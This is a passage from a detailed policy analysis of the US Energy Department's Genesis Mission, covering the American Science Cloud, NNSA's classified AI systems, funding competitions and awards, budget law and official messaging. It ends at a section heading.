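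The rule on synthetic DNA is the most direct safeguard against biological weapons, but it applies only when a laboratory buys genetic material or the equipment to make it. It doesn't cover an AI model that proposes a harmful sequence, or a paper that describes one. The rule also relies on the framework that Trump had ordered his science office to revise or replace ten months before DOE issued the call, which suggests the new version still wasn't ready.

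The Department of Energy (DOE) exempts its national laboratories and their subcontractors from these rules and the call's other administrative provisions, because the laboratories work under existing contracts with the department. The laboratories must still follow DOE's own orders, which apply through those contracts, but readers can't tell from the call which safeguards apply to a project at Livermore or Los Alamos.

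DOE planned to use "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract, with universities and companies, and warned that the call's administrative provisions might not apply under those either. A reader would have to see a particular team's signed agreement to know which rules bind it.

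## The American Science Cloud and the separate classified systems

The Genesis Mission's scientists and weapons designers share a technical plan, many leaders and some software, but mostly work on separate computers. Unclassified research uses the American Science Cloud (AmSC), which links the computers, instruments and data of DOE's science laboratories. NNSA keeps its classified data on its own systems, and in June 2026 it announced a classified commercial cloud for its first Genesis work. Software can move fairly easily from the open systems to the classified ones, but much less can move back.

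### One platform, several names

The American Science and Security Platform, which Trump ordered DOE to build, covers both sides. It includes computers, laboratories, data and "production capabilities", according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform*. Those capabilities include the weapons plants. Grisham (2026), who works at Sandia and helps lead the mission's data team, wrote in a presentation to DOE data specialists that the infrastructure team must make systems work together across DOE facilities and the plants.

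AmSC is the open part of the platform. The Department of Energy calls it "the open platform for the Genesis Mission" in its fiscal 2027 budget request. According to the department's March slides, two groups are building the platform. The Office of Science funds AmSC and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which develops AI methods for the laboratories, while NNSA funds its own teams.

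A third name, the American Science and Security Cloud, blurs this distinction. Cindy Lee uses it in an article for the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Berkeley Lab. She defines it almost word for word as DOE defines the whole platform, including the production capabilities. But she also writes that Oak Ridge National Laboratory coordinates the system, and the services she describes are AmSC's. So in practice the name refers to AmSC, and the word "Security" doesn't mean that the system holds nuclear secrets.

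### A common way into separate laboratories

Congress funded the American Science Cloud (AmSC) through the tax and spending law of July 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that DOE received $40 million for it four months before Trump announced the Genesis Mission, which then adopted AmSC as its infrastructure. The project started in October 2025, a month before the executive order.

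AmSC is a federation, so each laboratory keeps its own machines and data. DOE's research network, ESnet, already connects all 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities, which are large instruments open to outside scientists. But the sites have dozens of different login systems and interfaces, a problem that AmSC's deputy lead, Inder Monga, explains in ESnet's *Q&A* (2026). A biologist who wants to analyse Californian data on a computer in Tennessee may need two accounts and must learn two sets of commands. With AmSC, the biologist should be able to log in once, search one catalogue and use the same commands at every site.

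The services fall into four groups, according to the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*. Data services help people find and move datasets, and model services do the same for AI models. AI services train and run models on the largest machines, and infrastructure services provide computing, storage and networking. DOE also wants AI agents to be able to use all four groups, so that a scientist could ask in ordinary language for data on critical minerals and an agent would search the catalogue.

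The main computers behind AmSC are Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and Perlmutter at Berkeley. Scientists compete for time on them. DOE is partnering with companies to add more machines, including Lux with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. The president's 2027 budget would support seven AI supercomputers, all at Argonne and Oak Ridge, which are both science laboratories.

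Lockwood writes that AmSC has "virtually nothing to do with" commercial cloud companies, because DOE chose to build its own system. This is still true of AmSC's core, but Monga says AmSC now also gives scientists access to commercial clouds and leading AI models.

ModCon supplies much of the AI that scientists use through AmSC. It prepares data, builds frameworks for AI agents, tests models and negotiates agreements with companies. It began with 16 teams working on subjects such as the power grid, fusion and particle accelerators, according to the Department of Energy's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026). All 17 laboratories take part in ModCon, but no weapons laboratory leads any of the 16 teams.

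The American Science Cloud (2026) presented its first results in a webinar in January 2026, three months into the project. Users could log in with accounts from two sites and move data between Oak Ridge and Berkeley, but the main dashboard was still a mock-up. Two days later, five of ModCon's teams tested the login, the data catalogue and access to computers, and found gaps in everything except raw computing, according to slides from the Department of Energy (2026).

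### From an X-ray scan to a trained model

One of those 16 teams, SYNAPS-I, applies AI to experiments at DOE's X-ray and neutron facilities. Much of its work involves tomography, in which an instrument takes X-ray images of a sample from many angles and software combines them into a three-dimensional picture, as in a hospital CT scan.

Suppose a scientist from the agriculture department scans plant roots in soil at the Advanced Light Source. With all of AmSC's planned services in place, the data would go through five steps:

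1. The platform's transfer service sends the X-ray images to a supercomputer.
2. A job scheduler starts the software that turns them into a three-dimensional picture.
3. The team registers the dataset in AmSC's catalogue with a "data card", which describes where the data came from and how others may use them.
4. A researcher picks an existing model from the model catalogue and trains it further on this scan and similar ones, perhaps to tell roots from soil.
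5. The team stores the trained model on the platform, and scientists at other facilities run it on their own scans.

The SYNAPS-I team has started using the services in the first two steps. Dylan McReynolds, who runs data platforms for the Light Source's computing group, told Lee that he was looking forward to the last step because the team would no longer have to reload its models for every new dataset. SYNAPS-I covers 17 tomography instruments, which together run hundreds of experiments a year.

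Lee reports that AI has cut some of this analysis from months to minutes. Most of that speedup comes from the team's neural networks. McReynolds says the team could already do all this before AmSC, and that the new services mainly make it easier to share models with other facilities and to maintain the system. The benefit is modest for one laboratory but could be large across 17 instruments, where each group would otherwise build its own tools.

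### How much data the platform can use

The most important dataset sizes that DOE and its partners have published are very approximate:

| Data | Where they come from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, neutron, particle and nuclear physics experiments | DOE's accelerator-based user facilities | "Exabytes", with "multiple petabytes" curated |
| OpenCosmo, data about the universe | DOE's computing centres | Petabytes |
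| GlueX nuclear physics experiment | Jefferson Lab in Virginia | Not given |
| DIII-D fusion experiment | General Atomics in San Diego | Not given |
| Spaceflight, deep-space and Earth observations | NASA, as a partner | Over 150 petabytes |

The first four rows come from the January webinar. The NASA figure comes from SatNews (2026) and covers data from outside DOE. The White House expects NASA and the other participating agencies to use the platform. The historic weapons archive, much of it classified, is a separate collection.

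Even if the user facilities had only one exabyte (1,000 petabytes) of data and had curated nine petabytes of it, less than 1 percent would be ready for other people to use. The rest may lack labels or a record of how the instrument was set up. Darío Gil, the mission's director, said in November 2026 that making datasets "AI-ready" would still take "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The size of DOE's collections is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI model can learn from them now.

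### NNSA's own computers

NNSA cannot put its most important data on AmSC. Much of the weapons laboratories' knowledge is Restricted Data, a legal category of secret information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Staff may see this information only if they need it for their work, and may handle it only on approved systems.

NNSA's largest machine is El Capitan at Livermore, which ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer when it debuted in November 2024. NNSA used El Capitan and Venado, a machine at Los Alamos, to design the test vehicle Aires Tide, which its announcement called the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The agency credited no AmSC computer, so it evidently counts its own supercomputers as part of the Genesis platform. It also plans two more systems from Hewlett Packard Enterprise that use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to an NNSA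 list of news items.

The classified cloud is newer. NNSA (2026) announced on 30 June that it had set up, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the first cloud with agency-wide approval to process information up to Secret Restricted Data. It will run NNSA's first Genesis projects and give designers and plant engineers the same tools for simulation, data analysis and product development. That should make it easier for sites to share design files, the hardest part of the Aires Tide project.

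A week after Trump signed the order that began the mission, NNSA asked companies how it could develop and use AI on classified systems. In January it began a $10 million pilot with AWS to test AI in a classified cloud, with money from the weapons programme, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

At an AWS event on the day of the June announcement, Williams explained why NNSA is relying on a company. He said NNSA had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but companies now spend far more on AI than the government does. An agency that takes five to seven years to buy a computer can't keep up, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). In a cloud, the supplier can replace the hardware and add new tools while NNSA keeps working.

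That argument holds for ordinary engineering software, but a classified cloud may not keep pace with industry as easily as a public one, because someone has to check each new tool before it is used with Restricted Data. NNSA's announcement also leaves out where the hardware is, who maintains it and which AI models the cloud offers.

### Open does not mean civilian

Monga describes AmSC as the infrastructure layer "for open science" within the Genesis platform. DOE's May 2026 presentation on ModCon names 12 laboratories as AmSC partners, and Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are not among them. Their absence fits Monga's description but is limited evidence for it, because the list also leaves out Ames, a materials laboratory in Iowa, and Savannah River National Laboratory.

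AmSC is also meant for some security work. On its website, it invites companies to test their technology on "scientific and national security workloads". AmSC will have secure areas for "sensitive or controlled work", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery*. Such work could involve commercial secrets or export-controlled technology, neither of which has to be classified.

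Research with military uses already runs on the open machines. In its computing budget, DOE highlights a simulation at Argonne of the heat and shock waves around a hypersonic vehicle. DOE says the findings could contribute to rocket cargo vehicles that SpaceX and the US Air Force are developing. A project that serves the armed forces can run on AmSC as long as it uses no secret data.

Weapons-laboratory staff also work on the open side. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 of the mission's projects, in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

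### What can cross between the systems

If the SYNAPS-I team trained a model to sharpen blurred X-ray images of batteries, engineers at Los Alamos could copy the model to a classified computer and train it further on X-ray images of mock weapon parts from the DARHT facility. Transferring the software and the original model to the classified computer would not reveal any secrets.

The improved model would have to stay there, because someone with access to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, might be able to recover details of the training images. The Los Alamos engineers could perhaps tell the SYNAPS-I team about a general programming error, once a reviewer had confirmed that the message contained nothing secret, but they couldn't send back the images that exposed the error.

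| What moves | From open to classified | From classified to open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, after security checks | Only after a review for secrets |
| General methods | Yes | Yes, if a reviewer finds nothing secret in them |
| Model weights | Yes, if the owner agrees | No, if the model learned from secret data |
| Staff | Yes, with clearance | Yes, but they must keep the secrets they know |
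| Data | Yes | No, unless officials declassify them |

NNSA stands to gain more from AmSC's software than civilian scientists do from NNSA's. Supercomputer designs from the weapons programme have spread widely, but an AI model trained on classified data is harder to share.

Rules for AI agents could move between the American Science Cloud and the classified systems as easily as software. A training presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) includes advice, from a working meeting on the mission's agents, that sorts tasks into four levels of risk. An agent that searches the literature needs only basic controls, such as a spending limit and a log of its actions. One that operates physical equipment needs a fixed procedure, independent monitoring and a way for people to shut it down. Nothing in this advice is secret, and it would suit a weapons experiment in Nevada as well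 as an X-ray instrument in California.

Catalogues are more difficult. ModCon wants a data card for every dataset "regardless of size, sensitivity, or publication state", according to the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*. Even the title of a secret dataset's card could reveal that a certain experiment took place, so many such cards would have to stay on the classified side.

Grisham's team nevertheless plans one federated data system for the laboratories, plants and outside partners, with green, yellow and red "security fabrics". She doesn't define the colours, though the weapons laboratories commonly use red for classified networks. Each organisation would keep control of its own data and decide who can use them. Grisham writes that federation will work only if people can carry out whole tasks across boundaries. The problems she lists as unsolved include whether an AI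 agent should have the same access as the person it works for. They also include the "mosaic effect", the same danger of combined facts that a searchable weapons archive creates, which would increase with an agent that can search dozens of catalogues in a minute.

### Shared leaders and Gil's promise

The two sides are most closely connected in their leadership. Of the 17 people Grisham names in the mission's technical leadership, nine work at the three weapons laboratories. These nine include the technical director, Brian Spears of Livermore, and at least one leader of each of the five technical teams. The Office of Science, DOE's applied energy offices and NNSA's weapons-simulation programme paid for the work she presented.

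*A National Security AI Platform* (Bremer, 2026), another Livermore presentation, has nearly the same platform diagram as Grisham's, with the label "National Security AI Platform" in place of "American Science and Security Platform". The similarity shows that the basic design depends little on the platform's purpose. Bremer's plan is for AI agents to run whole facilities and plants by fiscal 2028.

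In July, Gil said that NNSA would combine shared AI infrastructure with research challenges focused on its own mission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026). This matches DOE's decision in March to handle the security challenges through a separate mechanism. "Shared" probably means common software, models and data standards that each side would use on its own computers, since it can't mean that weapons scientists will put secret data on AmSC.

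This arrangement is efficient because the government pays once for tools that both sides need. It also makes it harder to separate the mission's science from its weapons work. An engineer who improves the shared agent software helps both battery researchers and warhead designers, and nobody has to decide which group the work is for.

### Commercial AI models at the weapons laboratories

On the open side, researchers reach commercial models through the Model Access Gateway, where they choose a model and receive a digital key without waiting for their laboratory to buy access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies contributing AI tools or computing credits to the mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). ModCon also publishes add-ons for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that give it scientific expertise and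 connect it to research data. Amazon says it provides leading AI models to staff across the national laboratories, which would include staff doing unclassified work at the weapons laboratories.

A warhead designer's question to a language model may itself contain a secret, so the model has to run inside the classified system, not on the internet. Grisham's diagram of the platform shows one language model in the cloud and another on a laboratory's own computers, which would allow this. OpenAI announced in January 2025, well before Genesis, that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. The AWS cloud gives NNSA another place to run such models.

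A company that serves a model over the internet can look for misuse and withdraw access. If the model runs on a classified network, the company would probably not see the questions or answers, so NNSA would have to do the monitoring. The agency would also have to test each new version before installing it, and weapons scientists might work with older models than their civilian colleagues.

Models with openly available weights avoid some of these difficulties. The Department of Energy (DOE) has announced a set of open models for science, which it is developing with companies. Once the weights are public, NNSA can copy them to a classified computer without sending anything back to the developer. These models, DOE's most open contribution to science, may therefore be among the easiest for weapons programmes to reuse.

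### Whether DOE met the August deadline

The order required DOE only to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform for at least one challenge by 21 August 2026, as far as the law and available money allowed (White House, 2025).

DOE showed the platform on 22 July, a month early, at a summit in Washington. After several delays, the audience saw a pre-recorded video, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Some people found this slightly disappointing, while others were glad to see a project still in progress. The video covered the gateway to commercial models, simulation agents and the laboratories' datasets. The single login had been a particular priority for Spears. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge, who leads AmSC, said it had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one. DOE said that 278 newly chosen research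 teams would get access.

DOE met the deadline under the order's undemanding wording, but it is doubtful that the platform had reached "initial operating capability." The phrase usually means that people can start using a system for its intended work. FedScoop reported that in February Gil had promised only a "minimum viable product" for 2026, which Bremer's plan treats as a separate milestone from initial operating capability. AmSC's schedule called for a "pre-production" system after 12 months, in autumn 2026. A video can show that the parts exist, but not that a research team is using them to make progress on a challenge.

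Aires Tide and SYNAPS-I provide better evidence. Aires Tide plainly relates to the challenge on design and production, but it is weak evidence about the new shared platform because it predates the order and used supercomputers that NNSA already had. SYNAPS-I is a more convincing case of early operation, though on a small scale, because it used AmSC's new transfer and scheduling services for real experiments. This work fits the challenge on autonomous laboratories.

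Most of the new teams had more work left to do. ModCon organised a hackathon for them, with the stated goal that every team would leave with "a strong starting point" for connecting its work to the platform.

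## What has been funded, and by whom

DOE funds the Genesis Mission's civilian research and its weapons work from separate accounts. It has published the rules, size and results of its main civilian competition, but much less about weapons spending. The clearest weapons figure is the $115 million that Congress gave NNSA for AI in July 2025, more than four months before the mission began. Comparing that figure with the civilian sums suggests a weapons share of 16 to 43 percent. NNSA's ordinary budget could include much more weapons funding for the mission.

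### How the $293 million competition worked

DOE opened the competition on 17 March 2026 and expected to spend $293.76 million from current and earlier budgets. Six offices took part: Science, Nuclear Energy, Electricity, Environmental Management, Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy, and Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation. The Office of Science joined in all 21 topics and was the only sponsor of seven, including quantum computers and particle accelerators, according to DOE slides.

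Teams could apply for either a Phase I or a Phase II award. A Phase I award gives a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to measure how much AI improves a piece of research. A materials group, for instance, might count its failed samples with and without AI. After six months, DOE decides whether the team may compete for more funding. A Phase II award gives a larger team roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE reached that range by multiplying the annual rate of a Phase I award by three to five. For example, $750,000 for nine months is $1 million a year, and five times that for three years is $15 million.

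A Phase I team needed partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or non-profits. A Phase II team had to include both a laboratory and a company. Companies had to pay at least 20 percent of their own research costs and half the cost of any demonstration. DOE expected to give companies up to about a fifth of their team's budget, so most of the public money should go to laboratories and universities.

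These sums exclude computing time, which DOE allocates separately. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), DOE warned applicants that demand would exceed supply, and in April it added computer availability to the factors it could weigh when choosing projects. It also removed two participating offices from topics they had no money for, and dropped one of the call's 99 focus areas as a result. Twelve other focus areas, all belonging to the critical minerals office, closed to Phase II applications. DOE proposed cutting that office's budget by 40 percent the same month, though the timing may be a coincidence.

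### Whether the weapons challenges were open to applicants

Applicants to the Department of Energy (DOE) call could not seek funding for any of the eight NNSA challenges. The call names the sponsoring offices under each of its 21 topics, and NNSA is not among them. Seventeen of the topics are civilian challenges from the February list, and the other four cut across fields: writing scientific software, scientific reasoning by AI, cybersecurity, and the flow of fluids in energy equipment. IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, noted the "incomplete overlap" with the 26 challenges and urged DOE to clarify which set of goals it was pursuing.

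The weapons laboratories could still compete for the civilian money, on the same terms as DOE's other laboratories. Some of the topics also pose technical problems much like NNSA's own:

| Civilian work the call invited | Sponsor | NNSA challenge with a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Review old nuclear documents faster and release them to industry | Nuclear Energy | Historic data |
| Draft safety and licensing documents for reactors | Nuclear Energy | Production safety |
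| Shorten the qualification of reactor fuels and structural materials | Nuclear Energy | Materials |
| Control high-powered lasers in real time and speed up experiments | Science | Experiments |

A tool from the first row would help staff find export-controlled information in an old report before a reactor company sees it. The same task is harder for NNSA's archivists because many of their documents are classified. They could borrow the method but would have to retrain the tool on their own records. NNSA may therefore get some useful software without paying for its early development.

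### Who won

DOE chose 278 projects in July, from the largest response it had ever had to a funding call, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead most of them, while companies are numerous as partners but seldom lead:

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
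| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| DOE and NNSA laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Non-profits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

The largest award is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy, not weapons. It is about a fifth of the competition's expected budget and four times the usual maximum for Phase II. DOE says the purpose is to supply affordable power by building nuclear facilities faster and more safely and cutting their operating costs. The release doesn't name the team that leads the project.

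In October DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and six Phase I awards. It put the year's total at 297 projects, although the three batches it announced add up to 296. At least nine of the 12 Phase II awards have leaders outside the weapons laboratories. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its demonstration fusion device, and Harvard will work on error correction for quantum computers. Fermilab, a civilian laboratory, will design rugged microchips for space, intense radiation and extreme cold. Of the nine projects, this one is the most likely to interest the military.

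The announced awards seem to cost more than the competition's $293.76 million budget. If the other 277 projects from July are all in Phase I, they cost between $139 million and $208 million. The nuclear energy award and the October awards raise the total to roughly $360 million to $430 million. DOE probably plans to pay for the later years of the large projects from future budgets, since it said in its slides that the size of Phase II awards depends on what Congress provides. The selected teams aren't guaranteed money, because DOE still has to negotiate terms with each team and can withdraw.

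Phase I teams have until 17 December 2026 to apply for Phase II, though DOE reserved the right to move the date. Teams chosen on 22 July would by then have had less than five months to sign an agreement, do the work and show a measurable benefit. DOE also plans a second competition in fiscal 2027.

### What the weapons laboratories won

Livermore leads ten of the projects, and Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13. The three weapons laboratories therefore lead 8 percent of the 278 projects and about a quarter of the 87 led by national laboratories. DOE didn't state in its July release how much each laboratory will receive. If all 23 are Phase I awards, they are worth between $11.5 million and $17.3 million in total, some of which will go to partners. The laboratories will also receive money as partners in other teams' projects.

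NNSA wants to spend $12.4 billion on weapons activities at the same three laboratories in fiscal 2027, according to the site tables in the Department of Energy's budget request. The 23 awards total less than 0.2 percent of that.

NNSA also funds science laboratories. The request would give $314 million from NNSA to Oak Ridge and $363 million to Pacific Northwest. About two thirds of this money is for nonproliferation, and nearly all the rest is for weapons activities. The office funding an award is therefore a better indication of its purpose than the laboratory receiving it.

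### The $115 million for nuclear security

The best-documented source of money is the tax and spending law of July 2025, which provides $115 million for "accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008*, 2025). NNSA may spend the money until 30 September 2029. Congress did not list projects or divide the money among laboratories. DOE's March slides do not identify NNSA's "separate mechanism" for the security challenges or give an amount.

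The law gave NNSA $3.885 billion in nine parts, with 3 percent going to AI. Larger amounts included $1 billion to speed up construction, $540 million for overdue maintenance, $400 million for the warhead of the new sea-launched cruise missile and $200 million for early studies of weapons.

How much of the $115 million belongs to Genesis is uncertain. Congress passed the law before the mission existed, and its wording would allow any AI work that serves nuclear security. IFP counts the money among the mission's funding sources, which is reasonable now that Williams has said all the agency's AI work will go through Genesis. If NNSA divided the money equally among its eight original challenges, each would get about $14 million, roughly as much as one large civilian award. That would pay for software and specialists but not for a new computer on the scale of El Capitan.

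The same law gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI in science, according to IFP. DOE cites that part of the law as one legal basis for its March competition, so some of the $150 million is probably already in the $293 million. The law also supplied the first $40 million for the American Science Cloud. Adding all these figures would count some dollars twice.

### The law that confines NNSA's AI money

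On 18 December 2025, less than a month after Trump launched the mission, Congress restricted how NNSA may use its AI budget. The two-part rule began as section 3117 of the annual defence authorisation act and is now section 6340 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025).

The first sets the limit. It applies to NNSA's money for fiscal 2026 and every later year, if the agency uses it for any of three things:

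- research and development in AI
- a programme to develop AI applications or manage their use
- computers and supporting infrastructure for AI, including the cost of keeping them running

NNSA may use such money only "to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration".

The second part clarifies that the limit doesn't stop another part of DOE, or another federal agency, from setting up a lasting AI research programme for national security. It also doesn't stop NNSA's laboratories and plants from helping such a programme, as long as the help goes to an organisation outside DOE that pays its full cost, including utilities and infrastructure, and doesn't interfere with the site's nuclear security work.

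Congress gave no reason in the text, but these conditions suggest that it wanted to protect NNSA's warhead budget. In 2025 the weapons laboratories had some of the government's best computers and AI specialists, and other agencies had good reason to want them. Without a limit, NNSA could have become the government's general AI laboratory for national security at the expense of that budget. Under the rule, other agencies can get help only if they pay for it.

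For Genesis, section 6340 does more to restrict how weapons money is spent than to keep scientific work from being used for weapons. NNSA could not use its AI budget to buy a computer for forecasting water supplies. The Office of Science can still pay Livermore for that forecasting, because the money never belongs to NNSA. Section 6340 does not prevent NNSA from copying software that the Office of Science has paid for, and software already moves more easily from open systems to classified ones than the other way.

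Section 6340 may also help explain why NNSA stayed out of the March competition. If NNSA had put AI money into a shared fund, it would have had to show that its share supported only nuclear security projects. But classification would have made a shared competition awkward anyway, so the law is unlikely to be the only reason.

Section 6340 may not cover the $115 million, because Congress provided that money for fiscal 2025 and the section's limit starts with money for fiscal 2026. The gap is probably harmless, since the earlier law already confines the sum to nuclear security. The phrase "nuclear security missions" is also broad enough to cover AI for any of the eight challenges.

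### What DOE and NNSA want for 2027

The Department of Energy asked Congress for $53.9 billion for fiscal 2027, including $32.8 billion for NNSA, according to its *Budget in Brief* (2026). NNSA's share of the department's budget would rise from 52 percent to 61 percent. The NNSA request is 29 percent above the agency's 2026 budget, or 12 percent above it if the 2026 figure includes the extra money from the July 2025 law.

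The request's summary tables have no line for AI or for Genesis. AI spending could fall under several headings, of which two are the most likely:

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile research, technology and engineering | $3.31 billion | $4.57 billion | Includes the weapons-simulation programme, which pays for supercomputers and AI agents |
| Information technology and cybersecurity | $688 million | $935 million | Includes cloud computing |

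These totals are much too broad to be estimates of AI spending, since the first also covers experiments, fusion research and the yearly assessment of the arsenal. But if NNSA spent just 2 percent of the two budget lines on AI, that would be $110 million in one year, nearly as much as Congress gave it for four years in the 2025 law.

NNSA plans to increase its budget for modernising production by $3.5 billion in one year, about 30 times the whole $115 million. The increase fits the main causes of delay in its plutonium work and suggests that NNSA isn't relying on AI as a substitute for new plants.

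On the civilian side, DOE asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would lead AI research and Genesis across the department. The money is for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. DOE would take it from unspent funds under the 2021 infrastructure law, so Congress would have to approve the new use. Because this is one-time funding, running the machines in later years would need new appropriations.

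IFP reported that shortly before DOE announced the July awards, the House had signalled that it would not include the $1.2 billion, and the Senate was still deliberating. In November, Gil was still stressing that the mission needed more money.

IFP supports more funding if DOE first sets clearer goals. It points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26, and recommends choosing a few challenges whose results Congress can measure. It would favour work that companies are unlikely to do, such as basic science, coordination of the electricity grid and classified research. Following that advice would reduce the number of challenges but could raise the weapons share of the money. DOE has instead lengthened the list, which makes it harder to tell what an extra billion dollars would achieve.

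### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Genesis has so far relied largely on money that DOE would have had anyway. Before the March competition closed, DOE had already awarded $320 million to build the platform. According to IFP, most of that money, and most of the $293 million, comes from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds that laboratories set aside for their own researchers' ideas. Spending money from either source on an AI project leaves less for other work, unless the project would have won the money without Genesis.

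The amounts for 2026 are modest. The $614 million equals about 7 percent of the Office of Science's annual budget, and some of it came from other offices and earlier years. Many winners work in fields the office already supports, such as particle physics and fusion, so Genesis changes their methods more than their subjects. Scientists who have little use for AI in their work have more reason to complain, because they can't easily compete for this money.

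The 2027 request would sharpen the conflict. DOE wants to cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, or 13 percent, to $7.14 billion, while creating the AI and quantum office with $1.2 billion. With a few smaller offices included, the total under Gil would rise by 1 percent, which allows DOE to say that it isn't cutting science. Whether research gains or loses depends on whether supercomputers count as research spending. For a university laboratory that needs money for salaries and equipment, the 13 percent cut is the more relevant number.

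Gil's call for more money would answer the objection only if Congress added to the existing research budget. If Congress bought the supercomputers but also accepted the cut, the mission would grow partly with money taken from other science. If it rejected both, Genesis would still have to draw on ordinary research funds. In either case, IFP warns against relying too heavily on the mission. It argues that small, early DOE investments contributed to later advances such as the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, and that some fields still lack the data or instruments AI needs.

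Weapons work inside Genesis has little to do with this dispute, because NNSA pays for it separately. The shift towards defence in DOE's overall budget is much larger than anything in the mission. Defence would take 77 percent of the 2027 request, up from 69 percent in 2026. NNSA would gain $7.4 billion, while the civilian total would fall by $2.5 billion. Despite its increase, NNSA would stop funding its Academic Programs line, which received $100 million in 2026. These figures support the concern that DOE is neglecting science for the sake of weapons better than the list of challenges does.

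### How large the weapons share is

In the July 2025 law, Congress provided $115 million for AI in nuclear security and $150 million for civilian AI, so nuclear security received 43 percent of the total. That is more than the 31 percent of the February list that the eight challenges make up. Including DOE's later platform awards and research competition raises the civilian total to about $614 million and lowers the nuclear share to 16 percent.

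Neither figure includes what NNSA spends on AI from its ordinary budget, so both may be too low. The lower one is also calculated as if the platform awards were entirely civilian, although NNSA can reuse some of the software. There isn't enough public evidence to say that most of the mission's money goes to weapons, but the share could be much larger than the list of topics suggests.

The table lists the public sums that bear most directly on DOE's work. Its rows overlap and should not be added together. It leaves out the White House's July figure of "more than $5 billion" for Genesis, which is a poor measure of DOE's own spending because the administration announced it along with the mission's expansion to more than 15 agencies. It also leaves out the $2.4 billion that technology companies have promised in AI tools and computing credits, because the real cost to the companies is hard to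 judge.

| Purpose | Amount | Source of the money | Status or missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the shared platform | $320 million | Mostly regular DOE research funds | Awarded |
| Civilian research projects | $293.8 million | Six civilian offices | 297 projects chosen; later years probably need more money |
| Civilian AI for science | $150 million | July 2025 law | Partly included in the rows above |
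| AI for nuclear security | $115 million | July 2025 law, through NNSA | Available until September 2029; the law gives no breakdown |
| Trial of AI in a classified cloud | $10 million | NNSA's weapons programme | Began in January 2026; may be part of the $115 million |
| The eight NNSA challenges | Undisclosed in DOE's March slides | NNSA | "Separate mechanism" |
| Civilian projects led by weapons laboratories | Undisclosed in DOE's July release; perhaps $12 million to $17 million | Civilian offices | 23 projects |
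| AI within NNSA's 2027 request | No separate line in the summary tables | NNSA | Part of a $32.8 billion request |
| New AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Unspent infrastructure funds | Requested for 2027 |

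## How officials describe the mission to different audiences

DOE plays down the weapons work in the Genesis Mission in most of what it writes for the general public, though it does not hide it. NNSA tells companies and defence specialists plainly that it wants new weapons sooner. DOE's press releases and websites mostly give examples from energy, physics and medicine, and mention "national security" without explaining that the phrase covers warheads. The White House did much the same when the mission began, then became more explicit in July 2026.

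### Four texts on the first day

The government published at least four texts about the mission on 24 November 2025. In his executive order, Trump recalls the Manhattan Project and gives the new computing platform a "national security and competitiveness mission". But he defines Genesis as a way to apply AI to "transformative scientific discovery", and he doesn't mention today's nuclear weapons.

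The White House's short press announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, compares the mission to the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. Kratsios promises breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials science, and the agencies he was to work with include the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The announcement doesn't mention weapons or national security, so someone who read only this would have taken Genesis for a purely scientific programme. The choice of Apollo proves little, because politicians invoke both projects for almost any large government effort, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright used both in one sentence that day.

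A longer White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), mentions national security in one of its headings, but the text under that heading is about falling drug approvals, protein structures and new materials.

The Department of Energy was more specific in its own release, which gave the mission three aims: energy dominance, discovery science and national security. It listed the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile under national security. It also quoted Williams, who said NNSA would use AI to "strengthen our deterrents" and keep a strategic edge over the country's adversaries. Los Alamos reposted the release with its own introduction, which listed nuclear deterrence first among the laboratory's achievements in computing.

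A reporter who read all four texts would have known on the first day that the mission included work on nuclear weapons. But the terms safety and reliability suggest maintaining existing warheads, which is much less controversial than building new ones.

### What NNSA told companies a week later

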